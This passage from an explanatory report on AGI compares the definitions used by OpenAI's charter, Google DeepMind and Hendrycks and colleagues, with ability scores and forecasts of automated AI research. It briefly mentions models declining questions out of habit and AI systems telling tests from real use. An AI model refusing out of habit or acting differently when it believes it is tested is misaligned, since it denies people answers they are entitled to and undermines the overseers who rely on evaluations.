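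Research judgement may be the most persistent obstacle. In 2025, *InnovatorBench* found that agents running on models such as GPT-5 were impatient, managed their resources badly and relied too much on standard patterns of reasoning. Those models are old now, but people at Google DeepMind still choose the research directions, design the experiments and work out why training has gone wrong. McCandlish reads METR's report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

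This doesn't rule out a large acceleration. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that AI research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it. If human judgement took up a tenth of the time and everything else became instant, research would go ten times as fast. It couldn't go any faster until AI took over that last tenth or people did it more quickly.

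METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next year. It isn't confident in this, since its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI that full recursive self-improvement would begin in three to twelve months. OpenAI's official target is more cautious. It aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028.

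Forecasts of how much AI will speed up AI research have a poor record, and recent ones have tended to be too low. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and now says he was seriously wrong. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate relies on unreliable data and that experiments would do most to improve it. Repeating METR's measurement would be a start. If Anthropic's models keep improving but the company's speed-up from AI stays near 2 times, the gains aren't compounding. A rise to 3 or 4 times without a matching rise in computing power would be strong evidence that they are.

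## Whether these capabilities would make a system general

The UK government said that a general system would need all six capabilities on its 2023 list under most definitions of AGI. It didn't say whether the six would be enough, and it introduced them with the words "these include", so it didn't present the list as complete. Whether a system needs all six, and whether they would be enough, depends on what AGI means, and the main definitions measure quite different things.

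### Three kinds of definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR's *AGI*, a short guide to the term, quotes this definition alongside cruder economic ones, such as $100 billion in profits. The charter defines AGI by the work a system can do, regardless of how it thinks. Whether a system qualifies depends heavily on what counts as "most" work, and the definition doesn't specify whether to count jobs, hours or wages.

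*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, grades systems by performance and breadth. Performance has five levels: Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. An Emerging system matches an unskilled person, and a Superhuman one outperforms everybody. Because breadth is a separate scale, a chess program can be Superhuman but narrow. The paper rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI because it covered many fields but did worse than the median skilled person in most of them. The next level, Competent, is closest to what most people had meant by AGI, as Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. *Levels of AGI* grades autonomy separately.

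The third kind of definition comes from human psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying which of people's test scores tend to correlate.

Three imaginary systems show how far these definitions can disagree. For *Levels of AGI*, passing here means reaching Competent.

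| System | OpenAI's charter | *Levels of AGI* | *A Definition of AGI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does all desk work but can't control a robot | Passes only if desk work is most of the valuable work | Passes | Loses nothing for lacking a body |
| Keeps excellent notes but never changes its weights | Passes if its work is good enough | Passes if its work is good enough | Scores at most about 90% |
| Answers any question expertly but never acts unless asked | Fails | Passes, with low autonomy | Could score 100% |

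The definitions also lead to different conclusions about real systems. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only if AGI meant doing better on a chosen set of tasks. It failed under *Levels of AGI* and *A Definition of AGI*, and there wasn't enough evidence about jobs to settle it under the charter. Much of the claim's appeal comes from the phrase "well-educated adult", but outperforming such a person at many tasks is much easier than matching them at everything they can do.

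The claim also failed under François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests, and the best entry in a 2025 contest solved only 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. That verdict is out of date now that GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in the adapted setup. But ARC Prize itself warns against treating such a score as proof of AGI, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

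### The scores in "A Definition of AGI"

Hendrycks and colleagues divide cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
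| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Twelve of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from handling images and sound. Both models scored zero for storing new memories. The tests for this include requests such as summarising the ending of a draft that the user shared yesterday. "Retrieval" is a separate ability that covers recalling what the model learned in training and doing so without making things up.

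The total is a plain sum, so a system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in storage would score 90%. It could pass a law exam in the morning and not remember taking it that afternoon. Hendrycks and colleagues point this out, call the condition "amnesia", and recommend publishing all ten scores rather than just the total.

They also compare a mind to an engine that is limited by its weakest parts. A sum doesn't behave like that. A geometric mean comes closer:

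$$100 \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{10} \frac{s_i}{10}\right)^{1/10}$$

Here *s* is the score for each ability, out of 10. The system with amnesia would now get 0%, but so would GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that would hide all the progress between them. If the system with amnesia scored a single point for storage, its total would rise from 0% to 79%. With either formula, the total isn't much use without the ten separate scores.

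### Why long contexts and retrieval don't count

Hendrycks and colleagues call using a long context window as long-term memory a "capability contortion", in which a strength in one ability covers for a weakness in another. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation, strain the model's attention and won't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They also think retrieval hides the fact that the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training and has no lasting record of its own experience that it can update. They would accept as long-term memory something like a LoRA adapter that keeps adjusting the weights as the model works.

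The example questions, however, don't test where a system's memory is stored. An agent that kept good notes could look up yesterday's draft and summarise the ending. If it did this reliably, a marker who saw only the answers would have to give it the points.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, takes the opposite approach. Its framework is neutral about how a system remembers and tests the whole system, including its built-in tools. It treats learning as a separate ability, including picking up skills through practice. This seems better because evaluators can then measure whether notes are enough instead of ruling them out in advance. One drawback, which the paper acknowledges, is that a history test no longer measures what a system remembers if the system can search the web during it. Burnell and colleagues want human participants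 to have the same tools.

### Equal weights and the human template

Equal weights produce some odd results. Planning is worth 1% of the total, the same as doing simple sums quickly or keeping a musical beat. Avoiding hallucinations is worth 4%, and autonomy is worth nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

The abilities also overlap, so one weakness can lower a model's scores on several of them. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text. A model that processes images poorly will therefore lose points for reasoning as well as for vision.

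A deeper objection is that the theory describes how abilities vary among people. Anyone who can do calculus can almost certainly remember what they had for breakfast, so an examiner doesn't need to check. A machine can have one of these abilities and completely lack the other. Aguilera Briones adds that even a test that has been used for a century may measure something different when a machine takes it.

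Hendrycks and colleagues don't fully follow the human template either. One review of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, including touch, smell and movement, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues leave these three out of *A Definition of AGI* because they want to measure the mind rather than the body. Machines also have abilities with no human counterpart. Burnell and colleagues give the example of lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

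There seem to be no official scores for 2026 models. In August, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relied on the 2025 figures. Of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked, 33 were outside memory storage. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, expected ordinary engineering to gain most of those 33, but thought storage would need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. He gave a public model a 50% chance of scoring above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A score above 95% requires more than half the points for storage, so a system with amnesia could not reach it.

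### Is every item necessary?

A system that can do all desk work but can't control a robot meets METR's working definition of AGI, which covers only non-physical work. Most other definitions don't require a body either. The system would still need the fifth item on the list, an understanding of the physical world, because desk workers plan warehouses and assess storm damage from photographs, and both tasks require a sense of how objects behave.

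Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that requiring a body is a bias against machines. They point to Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, replies that Chen and colleagues defined general intelligence as doing almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and that controlling movement is one of them. His objection is fair, but it shows a fault in the wording of their definition more than a reason to think that intelligence requires physical movement.

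A system with fixed weights and excellent notes is harder to classify. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares working with current AI to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job" (The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*). With perfect notes, the recruit could at least read about earlier work each morning, but notes have so far conveyed facts better than judgment.

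But if the notes did work for every job, nothing in the charter or *Levels of AGI* would rule the system out. Nothing in the 2023 list would either, since it includes "some capability to self-improve" without mentioning weights. Most work requires getting better with experience, and changing the weights is only one way to do that.

The case for requiring autonomy is the weakest. Of the three definitions, only the charter requires it. Chen and colleagues compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked but could still count as intelligent. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, objects that a generally intelligent system must be able to form and pursue new goals in unfamiliar situations. That may be true of some kinds of intelligence, but a few lines of software can prompt such a model to choose its next goal. Agency is much harder to add, and a system needs it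 far more than the ability to act unprompted if it is to do whole jobs.

### Are the six enough?

Right after the list, the UK government named other abilities that future systems might have. These included recognising their situation, such as whether they are in a test or in real use, and cooperating, coordinating and negotiating with people and other AI systems.

A purchasing agent could have all six capabilities and still make costly mistakes. It might remember every past order, plan deliveries well, get its facts right, work unattended and know how many pallets fit in a lorry. But if a supplier asked what its budget was and it gave the correct figure, the company would end up paying the maximum, even though none of the six capabilities had failed. The agent could do similar damage by mistaking the live order system for a practice copy.

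The sixth item, self-improvement, might make the list sufficient, but the government didn't specify how much it meant by "some" ability to improve. An agent that learned from experience as well as a person does would notice what happened to the price and stop revealing its budget. A list that required this much improvement may well be sufficient, because the agent could acquire whatever it lacked, but one that required only saving a few preferences clearly wouldn't be.

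Burnell and colleagues include social cognition among their ten abilities, and expect that a serious weakness in any of them would prevent a system from doing some things that most people can. *A Definition of AGI* allots 2% of its score to working out what other people believe, and GPT-5 got full marks for it. That skill helps in a negotiation, but a negotiator also has to decide what to reveal, when to concede and when to walk away.

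The survey by Akinrele and colleagues, from August 2026, divides the remaining gaps differently.

| 2023 list | Nearest gap in the 2026 survey | What the survey adds |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Persistent state modelling | Revising related beliefs when a fact changes |
| Planning and reasoning; autonomy and agency | Goal-directed autonomy | Choosing goals and sticking to them |
| Accuracy | Self-monitoring and control | Detecting errors and knowing when to stop |
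| Physical understanding | Environment interaction | Using tools and feedback, including in software |
| Improvement after release | Learning and adaptation | Updating knowledge without creating contradictions |

The biggest change is in the third row. Accuracy is whether an answer is right, while self-monitoring is the system's ability to tell whether it is right. Akinrele and colleagues report that small changes in wording can alter a model's stated confidence without changing how accurate its answers are. A system that could identify missing information could look for it, but the researchers argue that models learn to decline questions out of habit, without working out what information is missing.

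Self-monitoring should be listed separately because the other capabilities depend on it. An agent has to notice that its plan isn't working before it can change the plan, and that a note is out of date before it can correct the note. The purchasing agent would have to recognise its mistake before it could learn from it. But Akinrele and colleagues ran no tests of their own, and many of the studies they cite are of older models, so their survey is a better guide to which capabilities matter than to how badly the models of late 2026 perform on them.

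They also list the lack of "intrinsic drives" as a limitation. This is more debatable, because most employers would be happy with a system that pursued their goals well and had none of its own.

### Has AGI already arrived?

Chen and colleagues, two philosophers and two other researchers, made the most careful case that AI has already reached general intelligence in *Nature* in February 2026. They argue that general intelligence has no sharp boundary, and that people should judge machines by what they do, as they judge each other. They describe three tiers of evidence, which Johnson summarises in a University of California article. The lowest is adequate conversation, the middle includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discovery. They consider the lower two met and the highest unnecessary, since hardly any people reach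 it. This year's mathematical proofs have strengthened their case.

The best-known claims are much vaguer. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Brockman conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to The Hornet's *Special Edition*. Huang had made a similar claim months earlier, based on whether an agent could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, but he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0% (R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*). Both men's companies profit from excitement about AI, and the UK government warned in 2023 that this incentive would influence such statements.

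AGI Society adds that a claim about one system needs evidence from that system. The Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI announced within days of these remarks, came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. A company's models may together cover a range of abilities that no single model has.

Some critics object to judging systems by their behaviour at all. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued on Daily Nous that a gigantic look-up table could in principle give all the right answers without being intelligent, so it matters how a system produces them. He is right that answers alone can't prove intelligence. But a look-up table works only if somebody has already filled it in, and models have now solved problems to which nobody knew the answer. Gary Marcus, who calls language models "deeply flawed imitators", nevertheless co-wrote, with 32 others, the definition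 under which GPT-5 scored more than halfway to AGI.

The stronger argument against Chen and colleagues is that there is little evidence that any current system can do a job for years and get better at it, as an architect can. The failure of agents on most freelance projects isn't enough to show that they are wrong, since no single person could do all those projects either. An architect, for example, usually can't compose music. Today's models have a wider range than any human being, so Chen and colleagues are right if "general" means range. If it also means being able to grow into a job, as most people can, AGI hasn't arrived.

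The label matters where a contract or a law depends on it, and Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the definition then has real power. For judging danger or usefulness, the UK government's preference for looking at capabilities and use instead of the label is sound. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to mount sophisticated cyberattacks could arrive before AGI. OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can break into well-protected systems unaided, and a low score for memory between conversations would not make it any safer.
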